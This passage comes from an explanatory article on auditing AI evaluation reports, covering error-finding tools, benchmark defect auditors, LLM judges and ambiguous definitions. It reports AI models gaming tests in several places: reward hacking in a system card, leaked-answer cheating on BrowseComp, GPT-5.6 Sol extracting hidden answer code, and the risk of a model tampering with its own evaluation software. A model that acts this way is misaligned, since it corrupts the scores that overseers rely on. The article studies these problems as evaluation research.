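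The Checker was less reliable at deciding which mistakes mattered. People judged 86 of the 263 real mistakes to be potentially serious, and the Checker had marked 62 of those. The people judging also disagreed with each other about some cases.

Correcting mistakes was harder than detecting them. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the Checker suggested 207 corrections, and 157 were right, which is 75.8% of the suggestions but only 65.4% of the mistakes. The paper's abstract gives 75.8% as the share of mistakes with a correct fix, which is an internal error. GRIM could not have caught it, because the percentage is possible and the arithmetic is right. An auditor would have to notice that the abstract and the body use the same percentage for different totals.

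### Errors that authors acknowledged

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports much worse results on real errors. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 published papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction. They include 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, and 18 data inconsistencies, such as values that differ between the text and a table. The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3, had 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision.

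Part of the precision gap comes from differences in scoring. Son and colleagues counted a finding as correct only if it matched one of the 91 acknowledged errors, and 76 of the papers had just one. On one of those papers, a model that found the acknowledged error and four other real mistakes would get 20% precision. By contrast, the people who checked the Correctness Checker's findings accepted any real mistake, however small.

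Son and colleagues think that their scoring rarely penalised models for finding real errors. Experts examined what o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had flagged in two of the papers, and found only one mistake that the benchmark had not listed, a wrong unit. Two papers are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that most of the models' findings were wrong.

Auditors of evaluation reports could easily make the mistake behind one of those wrong findings. A chemistry paper gave an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M but used 0.2 M in its procedures, and o3 reported a contradiction. The lower figure was for the final mixture and the higher one for the acid before mixing. Similarly, a system card can give two different scores for "the model" on the same test, both correct, if they come from different snapshots.

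Scoring rules for unlisted mistakes cannot explain the difference in recall. The errors in SPOT were probably harder to find, since authors and often reviewers had missed them, whereas some of the planted mistakes were simple miscalculations or wrong citations. Many SPOT errors also required looking closely at images. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors but none of the duplicated images. The Checker also used a newer model and had a second stage.

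A 2026 result supports the idea that newer models do better. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55.2% of them in a single reading. Their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 89.7%. PAT splits a paper into sections, gives more computing time to the difficult ones, has separate agents review each section with the full paper as context, and then combines and checks their findings.

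| System | Errors to find | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness Checker (GPT-5) | 90 planted in five AI papers | 60.0% | 83.2%, measured on 60 published papers |
| o3 on SPOT | 91 acknowledged errors of all types | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single reading | 29 SPOT equation and proof errors | 55.2% | Not reported |
| PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 29 errors | 89.7% | Not reported |

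Jayaram and colleagues put o3's 21.1% in the same table as their own two Gemini scores, under a title that refers only to equation and proof errors. A GRIM check suggests a mismatch, because the Gemini scores correspond to 16 and 26 of the 29 errors, but no whole number out of 29 gives 21.1%. That figure is an average over eight runs on all 91 errors, including those in images. Jayaram and colleagues do warn that the numbers are not directly comparable, because their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error while SPOT's was stricter.

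The lack of a precision figure is a bigger problem for anyone choosing an auditor. Repeated readings find more errors but also produce more false findings, and someone has to check every finding. The closest substitute is the authors' survey on an earlier version of PAT. Only 55.8% of respondents at STOC and 64.8% at ICML, a machine-learning conference, considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Some complained about false findings caused by the model's outdated knowledge, which the developers say they have since addressed with better search tools. An auditor with the same weakness might flag the name of a new AI model as a mistake.

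None of these tests used evaluation reports. Jayaram and colleagues also left out SPOT's data inconsistencies, which are more like the errors we would expect in a system card than faulty proofs are. We therefore know that language models have become much better at finding errors in proofs, but we have less evidence about whether they can find a wrong number in a table.

### A correction in a system card

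Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 offers a real case. One of its tests measures reward hacking, or gaming a task instead of solving it, for example by writing code that returns the expected answer without computing it. Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly and recorded how often they cheated, then repeated the test with an instruction not to cheat.

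Anthropic published the card in May 2025. On September 2, it corrected the results obtained with the instruction and noted the change in the card's changelog. The cheating rate rose from 5% to 19% for Opus 4 and fell from 10% to 7% for Sonnet 4, so Opus 4 now had the higher rate.

An auditor almost certainly could not have caught this error from the original text alone, without the transcripts or the classifier's output. Both 5% and 10% are plausible rates, and the table's caption appears to have been consistent with them. According to the caption, the instruction reduced cheating by "over 9×" for Opus 4 and "4.5×" for Sonnet 4, which fits the original figures if both models cheated on a little under half the tasks without the instruction.

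In the corrected card, Anthropic changed the table but not the caption. Both models now have a rate of 51% without the instruction, so the reductions are about 2.7× for Opus 4 and 7.3× for Sonnet 4. The caption still gives the old ratios. It also still names Opus 4 as the best performer with the instruction and suggests on that basis that Opus 4 may be easier to steer away from cheating. In the new table, Sonnet 4 has the lower rate with the instruction, so by the same reasoning it may be the easier one to steer. A script could catch the wrong ratios if someone told it which cells to divide, and a language model could notice that the caption names the wrong model as best.

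Anthropic had already published the correct numbers on August 5, in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, so for the next four weeks the addendum and the May card gave different results for the same test. An auditor that compared every new card with the older ones could have flagged the conflict the day the addendum came out, even though nothing in the May card alone showed that these figures were wrong.

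## Unreliable observations: whether the recorded scores can be trusted

Like Anthropic's original cheating rates, a score can look plausible and still be wrong, because it depends on the tasks, answer keys, graders and machines behind it. Here are five ways they can fail:

- *A broken task.* Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for agents working from a command line, includes one about running Windows 3.11 in an emulator. The test could reach the emulator only through a file at one particular path, which the instructions did not mention.
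- *A wrong answer key.* In a Thai exam that researchers use as a benchmark, scanning software misread the numeral seven as three, which changed the question so that the official answer no longer fitted.
- *A leaked answer.* A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers online.
- *A faulty grader.* A grader that accepts only "4" will reject "$4.00".
- *A failed run.* The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 doubled the memory for one task to stop machines running out of it while unpacking software.

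Each of these looks like an ordinary pass or failure in the results, so an auditor needs evidence beyond the report. (A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, but then the record is accurate and the doubt is about what can be inferred from it.) Outsiders can inspect the tasks in public benchmarks even if the developer shares nothing, but not those in private tests such as Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions.

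### Inspecting the tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), which uses two agents to look for defects in individual tasks. The first agent downloads the benchmark and lists where to find each task's instructions, reference answer, tests and other files. The second, running on Claude Opus 4.7, opens those files and looks for mismatches between what the instructions require and what the tests accept. It can work from the task alone (static mode) or also read records of models attempting the task (trajectory mode).

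ABA's rubric is based on a thought experiment about whether most of five experienced people in the field would produce a passing solution if they saw the instructions but not the tests.

| Severity | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (none) | The instructions are sufficient and the tests are fair |
| 1 (minor) | A competent person could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose another reasonable reading that the tests reject |
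| 2 (major) | The instructions leave out something that no expertise can supply, or the tests check for something else |

A task gets 0 if it is merely difficult, or if it is vague but people in the field would know what to do. For every defect, the agent must cite a file as evidence, suggest a fix, and say whether the problem is in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues ran ABA in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks appear in at least two of five recent model release reports, and the rest come from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. ABA reported a major defect in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor defects in another 15.1%. The rate of major defects was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%).

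The safety figure, which would alarm readers of system cards, varies widely between benchmarks. ABA reported major defects in 12 of 150 tasks in DeceptionBench and in 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. When an auditor flags nearly every item, its rubric may not suit the benchmark.

Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings. They judged 73% correct, or 91% if partly correct findings count. (An appendix gives the number as 54, but no whole number out of 54 rounds to 73%, so 56 is probably right.) The findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks. None of these covered medicine or safety, the two areas where ABA reported the most defects, so the review doesn't measure ABA's precision there.

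To measure recall, Wang and colleagues extracted 21 defects from repairs that the Terminal-Bench 2 maintainers had made independently. ABA in trajectory mode, running on the older Opus 4.6, found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Wang and colleagues left out four repaired tasks, including the one that ran out of memory, because they considered those repairs routine maintenance. Running out of memory can make a correct solution fail, so 14 out of 21 may slightly overstate recall.

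Run records greatly affect which major issues an audit finds. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with run records (trajectory mode) and without them (static mode), static mode flagged as major, on average, only 53% of the issues that trajectory mode did. Most of the extra findings may well be real, since reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major trajectory findings on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. But anyone can run a static audit of a public benchmark, for about $0.60 per task.

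### What happens to the scores

When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that ABA had flagged in trajectory mode, average scores rose by about 10 percentage points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Removing only the tasks with major defects raised the SWE-bench scores by about five points.

Some rankings on SWE-bench Verified also changed. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. These moves reflect small differences in score. The system that rose went from 74.8% to 88.0% and the one that fell went from 76.8% to 87.5%, so they were two points apart before and half a point apart afterwards. Many systems have nearly the same score, so a handful of tasks can reorder them.

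It is also hard to tell how much of the ten-point rise comes from the defects. Removing tasks that models tend to fail will raise scores whether or not the tasks are broken, and in trajectory mode ABA has information about which attempts failed, which may influence what it flags. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that ABA also flagged a fair number of tasks that the models had passed, so it was not flagging tasks solely because models failed them. A stronger test would be to repair the flagged tasks and run the models again. If a model then passed a task it had failed before, the defect probably caused the earlier failure.

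### Cross-checking the parts of a task

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which puts a task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings into one long prompt and asks a language model to find places where they disagree. A script also runs some simple checks. The defects fall into four classes with 14 subclasses.

| Class | Subclasses | Example |
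| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | 3 | The instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another |
| Reference solution | 3 | The solution calculates the wrong deforestation rate |
| Evaluation | 5 | The instructions ask for chemical structures in a notation called SMILES, but the script looks for drug names |
| Environment | 3 | A software package that the task needs is missing |

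Under the prompt's rules, the model should report two findings as one defect if a single repair would fix both, and split a finding in two if someone could fix one part and leave the other broken. These rules would be just as useful for auditing reports, since an auditor can otherwise make its precision look better or worse by repeating findings.

BenchGuard also gives each finding a confidence score, the model's own estimate of the probability that the defect is real. It labels findings "Confirmed" from 0.8 upwards, "Likely" from 0.55 to 0.79, and "Possible" from 0.3 to 0.54, and drops anything lower. The label "Confirmed" is misleading, because no person has checked those findings. Tu and colleagues warn that nobody has calibrated the scores, so we don't know whether 80% of findings with a score of 0.8 are real.

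Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks. One was ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks. Its authors confirmed 12 defects, and BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 found 10 of them. The 12 defects came from BenchGuard's own audits, which could have missed others, so 10 out of 12 isn't a measure of recall.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 defects. The best single model, again Opus 4.6, found 13. Five models together found 20, or 23 with partial matches, for less than $15 in total. With the same model, ABA found 15 of the 24, slightly more than BenchGuard.

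The five models also produced 383 findings in total, far more than the number of known defects. In less than an hour, Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that matched nothing in the experts' revisions. They considered 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, or five distinct problems after removing duplicates. Most of the others were warnings about scoring, minor requests for clarification, or scientific choices that could affect the answer.

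No one has published a test of either tool on the biological or cyber evaluations in a system card. Both should transfer best to tasks that have instructions, a reference solution and a test script, provided the auditor can get the files.

### Clues in the pattern of answers

*Fantastic Bugs*, from Stanford AI Lab, uses a different method that needs only a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. Here is an invented example with six models and five questions, where 1 means the answer is correct according to the key.

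| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total on Q1–Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Q5 looks odd, because only the three weakest models got it right. Three statistics can pick up this pattern automatically.

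The *item–total correlation* measures whether models that do well on the whole test also tend to get a particular question right. In a common version, which leaves the question itself out of the total, the formula is

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $M_1$ is the average total of the models that got the question right, $M_0$ is the average total of those that got it wrong, $s$ is the standard deviation of the totals, and $p$ is the share of models that got it right. For Q5, $M_1$ is 1, $M_0$ is 3.67, $s$ is 1.49 and $p$ is 0.5, which gives $-0.89$. The other four questions have values between 0.45 and 0.69.

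The *scalability coefficient* compares two questions. In its usual form it is

$$H_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\min(p_i, p_j) - p_i p_j}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of models that got each question right, and $p_{ij}$ is the share that got both right. A value of 1 means that the two questions fit together as well as their difficulty allows, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Q2 and Q3 score 1. Half the models got Q3 right and the other half got Q5 right, with no overlap, so that pair scores $(0 - 0.25)/(0.5 - 0.25) = -1$.

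The *tetrachoric correlation* also compares two questions. It assumes that a hidden, normally distributed strength determines whether each answer is right or wrong, and estimates how closely the two strengths are correlated. It needs far more than six models to be useful.

If the average score is a good summary of what the benchmark measures, then under mild assumptions no two questions should correlate negatively, and every question should correlate positively with the total. A person reviews any question that fails either test. Q5 may have a wrong answer key, so that strong models lose the point for answering correctly. It could also be a good question about a different skill, in which case the mistake is averaging it with the rest.

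These statistics can't flag a question that every model fails, because there is no variation to correlate. An impossible task would go unnoticed, whereas ABA or BenchGuard might find the defect by reading the task. The method also needs question-by-question results for many models, but a system card usually gives only averages.

Stanford AI Lab tried the method on nine benchmarks, using results from the public leaderboard HELM. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each, and on the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of them were defective. After researchers revised the flawed questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

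Stanford AI Lab also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with their answer keys and some models' answers. People had found about 30 of these questions invalid, and 93.3% of the problems were in the grading. The lab reports that o1 identified the invalid questions with 98% precision. That can't be right if there were only 30, because even one false finding alongside 30 correct ones would lower precision to 96.8%. The 98% may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 judged correctly.

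### Benchmarks whose scores changed meaning

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after human engineers had checked that its 500 tasks were solvable, and stopped using it in February 2026. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the audit behind that decision. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

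That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score 83.6%. The real limit is probably higher, since some correct solutions may happen to pass. Anthropic reported a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the audit, and many of the model's failures may have been caused by faulty tests. A score well above 84% would be a reason to check for leaked answers.

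The audit is also a hard test for ABA. ABA flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples, without access to OpenAI's post. But in static mode it reported defects of any severity in at most 57 of the 500 tasks, so it must have missed at least 25 of the 82 if both audits count the same things as defects.

Switching to another benchmark may not help much. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer programming tasks, ABA reported major defects in 85 of 731 tasks and minor ones in 142. The human reviewers did not sample findings from this benchmark, so these counts are less certain than those for SWE-bench Verified.

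FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, needed even more repairs. According to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. A report that compares a score from before the update with one from after it compares results from two different tests. A script can catch this if the report gives the benchmark version, which is a good reason for reporting standards to require the version.

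### Leaked answers in a system card

Anthropic has twice corrected scores in the Opus 4.6 system card after finding that the model had cheated or come across leaked answers. In February 2026 it lowered the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved detection program found three cases of cheating that the original had missed.

In March Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online:

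| Setup | Cases the first program missed | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 3 | Marked all three answers wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the problems again; 8 answers were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

The numbers are consistent with each other. Each setup lost three correct answers and 0.24 points, which implies a test of about 1,250 problems. None of the corrections would have changed anyone's view of the model.

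The case is still useful because it shows that an auditor couldn't have detected the leaks from the original scores alone and would have needed the records of what the model had read online. An auditor could also question the correction on two points. Anthropic marked the single agent's three answers wrong without rerunning the problems, but in the other setup 8 of 11 answers were still correct on a second run, so the single-agent score may now be slightly too low. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so other single-agent scores may still include leaked answers.

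Leaks in the training data are harder to detect, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to look it up during the test. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Anthropic says it has some concerns that such leaks inflated the score.

The card also discloses that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it. A misaligned model could in principle have interfered with its own evaluation. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is a little circular if any of the evidence came from the same software. An auditor with access to the code could list the model's changes and have someone else review them.

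### Checking the LLM judge

Sound tasks can still produce unreliable scores if an LLM judge grades the answers badly. STREAM asks whether anyone validated the judge. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose a longer list of 45 questions, based on a review of the literature. To show that a judge is reliable, a report following their advice would include:

- the judge's exact version, the date of use, the settings and the full prompt;
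- the answers used to test the judge, which should include a random sample and some deliberately hard cases;
- checks that the judge measures the right thing, for example by comparison with human graders, and that it does so consistently;
- how the judge's verdicts became the final score;
- results for separate groups of answers as well as the average.

Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a judge validated in one study will work in another. A judge that grades summaries well may be bad at recognising a workable laboratory protocol, so it has to be validated on answers from the test in question.

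A single agreement figure can also be misleading. Go back to the invented Model M, and suppose that the judge had passed 12 of its 40 answers, which is 30%. Experts then grade the same 40 answers:

| | Experts: pass | Experts: fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: pass | 7 | 5 |
| Judge: fail | 1 | 27 |

The judge and the experts agree on 34 of the 40 answers, or 85%. That sounds good, but a useless judge that failed every answer would still agree with the experts on 32, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, adjusts for agreement by chance:

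$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders passed answers at their usual rates but at random. For this judge, $p_e$ is 0.62 and kappa is 0.61, while the useless judge has a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes raise or lower the score. This judge passed five answers that it should have failed and failed only one that it should have passed, so Model M scored 30% instead of the 20% it would have received from the experts. On a test for dangerous capabilities, wrongly failing answers would be worse than wrongly passing them, because it would make the model look safer than it is. Developers should therefore publish all four counts (correct passes, wrong passes, correct fails and wrong fails), from which anyone can calculate the rest.

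How much an auditor can recompute depends on what the developer shares. A script can verify the agreement figure and the score from the four counts. If the developer shares the individual verdicts, the script can also look for types of answer that the judge grades poorly. If the developer shares the transcripts, an agent can regrade the answers with a different model and send the disagreements to a person.

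Tu and colleagues faced the same problem, because they used an LLM judge to decide whether BenchGuard's findings matched the known defects. They checked by hand every exact match behind the score of 20 out of 24 on BIXBench and found no mistakes. This check guards against false matches but would not reveal real matches that the judge had rejected. They also report that three independent judges agreed exactly on 20 of the 24 defects. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since language models can share the same mistakes.

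Language models may also differ in how well they detect a faulty judge. BIXBench uses an LLM judge for some of its tasks. GPT-5.4 reported seven cases in which the judge would penalise valid alternatives, while the other four models reported none.

### Disputed answers

Some findings depend on whether an answer is correct, and a language model's opinion isn't enough to settle that in an expert field. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution leaves out two biological samples, an omission the instructions don't mention. All five models flagged this, though the expert reviewers had let it pass. Tu and colleagues suspect that the solution's author had a good methodological reason for the omission. The models were right that the instructions and the solution disagree, but a bioinformatician has to decide which one to change.

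Experts can be wrong too. In another BIXBench task, they added an instruction to give the answer as a decimal, although the judge already accepted percentages. Wang and colleagues point out that the people best qualified to judge a task are often those who wrote it, who may overlook the same assumption twice. An expert who did not help write the task would be a better judge.

Subject knowledge isn't always sufficient. A native Thai speaker who reviewed the Thai exam found reasoning questions whose official answers depended on cultural norms, a problem that outsiders often can't see even with translation software. Some of these questions may have no single correct answer. (When people disagree about what should count as success in the first place, the problem is the definition and not the data.)

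An auditor can make these disputes easier to resolve by quoting the task, giving both candidate answers with the evidence for each, and calculating the score under each answer. If the report's conclusion is the same under both, finding an expert is not urgent.

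## Ambiguous definitions: when a term allows several readings

Two people can agree on everything a model did in a test and still score it differently because they define success differently. Three faults cause this kind of disagreement, and each needs a different fix.

A report may leave a term undefined, like "the capability" in the invented passage about Model M, in which case its writers need to add a definition. A report may also use a term in two senses, as Anthropic did when it described CB-1 in one place as help with making a weapon and in another as help with making and deploying one. The writers then need to choose one sense and use it throughout. Or a term may have a clear definition that the test doesn't match, which is weak construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of commonsense reasoning, which is hard to separate from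 knowledge of facts. In that case the evaluators have to change the test or make a narrower claim, because rewording the definition won't help.

An auditor can find missing definitions and shifts of meaning by reading the report, but it also needs information about what the test involves to find weak construct validity.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three very different results for the same measurement, the model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length as the time a human expert would need. The name is easy to misread, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon is not how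 long the model can keep running.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. A model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half.

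The result therefore depends on which attempts METR counts as passes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
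| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The highest estimate is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

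If METR had followed its standard rule and reported only the 11.3-hour estimate, the model would have looked unremarkable. That estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The confidence interval would have made the report more misleading, because its upper bound of 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates. The interval accounts for the limited sample but not for other definitions of success.

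If METR had printed only the highest figure, the model would have appeared able to do work that takes a human nearly seven working weeks. The 71-hour figure would have been the least misleading on its own because its huge interval shows how uncertain it is, but readers wouldn't have known why it was so uncertain.

None of the three estimates shows what the model could have done without cheating, because an attempt that ended in cheating might have succeeded anyway. If METR detected all the cheating, the figure without cheating presumably lies between the lowest and highest estimates, but that range isn't very informative. Any cheating METR missed counts as success under all three rules. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

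METR's main conclusion is that it doesn't believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. METR bases this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An auditor should therefore rate the ambiguity as immaterial to that conclusion but highly material to ranking models by time horizon.

### A reworded threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold called CB-2 for models that could help develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reworded this threshold shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and printed both versions side by side in the model's system card.

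| | Old wording | New wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| How bad the weapon could be | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
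| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic regards the change as a clarification of what it had always meant. It believes its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. A critic of the card argues that the new wording makes the threshold harder to reach. A model could help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist, so a model below the new threshold may still have reached the old one.

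Anthropic's statement doesn't answer this objection. If the company had only raised the threshold, every model below the old threshold would also be below the new one, and its past arguments would still work. But the critic is asking whether models below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

But the critic leaves out that the new threshold also covers less severe weapons, so neither threshold is strictly higher than the other. For example, a model that greatly speeds up an expert-backed team working on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't stand in for a specialist, crosses only the old threshold. A model that can stand in for a specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, crosses only the new one.

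The change probably didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2 mainly because it is weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged under the old wording. If the comparison is sound, Opus 4.8 is below the old threshold too. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the automated biology tests, but Anthropic gives reasons for discounting both results.

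The rewording makes one remaining doubt look less important. Anthropic says it is uncertain how much Opus 4.8 could speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. That was close to the central question under the old wording, but speeding up experts is no longer enough to cross the threshold.

The new definition, which covers everything from designing a biological or chemical agent to disseminating it, is more precise, but the tests don't match it well. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, and just two of them were about CB-2. One involved designing RNA sequences and predicting how they would function. The other involved predicting which altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package properly. Anthropic describes both as "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, and neither directly tests whether the model could replace a specialist,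 so the argument has to rest mostly on the comparison with Mythos Preview.

### Testing rival readings

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that readers can miss a change of subject when the noun stays the same. A developer and a law firm may both say "the model", but the version the firm uses may be able to search for documents and have lawyers checking its work, unlike the version the developer tested. Reynolds proposes recording each study's object, population, conditions, outcome and period in a structured format, then comparing the records field by field.

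An auditor could apply the same idea to the terms within a single report:

1. Start from the report's conclusions and list the terms on which they depend.
2. Collect every use of each term, with any definition, and note what the term refers to each time.
3. Write down the readings that fit those uses. For each pair of readings, describe a case in which they come apart, as Model X and Model Y do for the two versions of CB-2.
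4. Recompute the score under each reading. If the claim isn't numerical, judge it again under each reading.
5. Flag the term if the result changes, and print the readings with their results.

Most terms in a report are a little vague, and the final step keeps an auditor from flagging all of them.

Writing rival readings takes some imagination, because different readings can fit the existing results equally well. Reynolds gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text. Both "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about supplied text" describe this success. They lead to different predictions about tasks where the model has to find the current law itself, and more questions of the original kind wouldn't show which description is right.

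Now take "solved" and "the capability" in the passage about Model M. Suppose that the evaluators counted 12 of the 40 attempts as solved, and that in six others the model reached its target only by exploiting a bug in the test software. Counting those six as failures gives a score of 30%. Discarding them gives 12 out of 34, or 35%, and counting them as successes gives 18 out of 40, or 45%. The passage doesn't define "the capability" either, so here are four possible readings:

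| What "the capability" means | At 30% | At 35% | At 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving at least one attack task | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| Solving at least 40% of them | Lacks it | Lacks it | Has it |
| Solving at least half of them | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Enabling a novice to carry out an attack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The auditor should flag "the capability" because, whatever the score, the claim that Model M lacks it is false under one reading and true under another. How "solved" is defined matters only if the evaluators had something like the 40% bar in mind. No definition can fix the problem with the bottom row, because the evaluators tested the model alone and not a novice using it.

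"Solved" is even more ambiguous on a cyberattack test, because breaking the test software could itself show the skill that the evaluators want to measure. Someone who knows the field would have to decide whether the bug that was exploited resembles weaknesses in real systems.

### How much of the procedure works

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for most of its steps is indirect. Opritoiu's checker was usually right about what research papers contained, but none of its questions were about the meaning of a term. The Correctness Checker missed many of the mistakes planted in ordinary text, so a similar tool would probably miss many shifts in a term's meaning.

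Auto Benchmark Audit comes closer to writing rival readings, because it looks for reasonable readings of a task's instructions that the tests would reject. But it often classifies these mismatches as minor defects, and people checked only a sample of the major defects.

METR was able to recompute its estimate under three readings because it had the individual attempts and had already labelled the cheating. An auditor with only the published estimate of 11.3 hours could have asked what counted as success, but couldn't have calculated the other two estimates.

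*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* judged claims again, using language models to help examine whether stricter or more lenient scoring would change its conclusions. The researchers made the final decisions but didn't measure how reliable the models were at this task. Reynolds demonstrates the record-by-record comparison on a legal case with hypothetical results, so the comparison is still a proposal.

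### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Bean and colleagues manually checked definitions and construct validity in 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences and narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini then screened the papers on three of the four inclusion criteria, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 84% on 50 papers that people had also labelled. This left 522 papers, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445.

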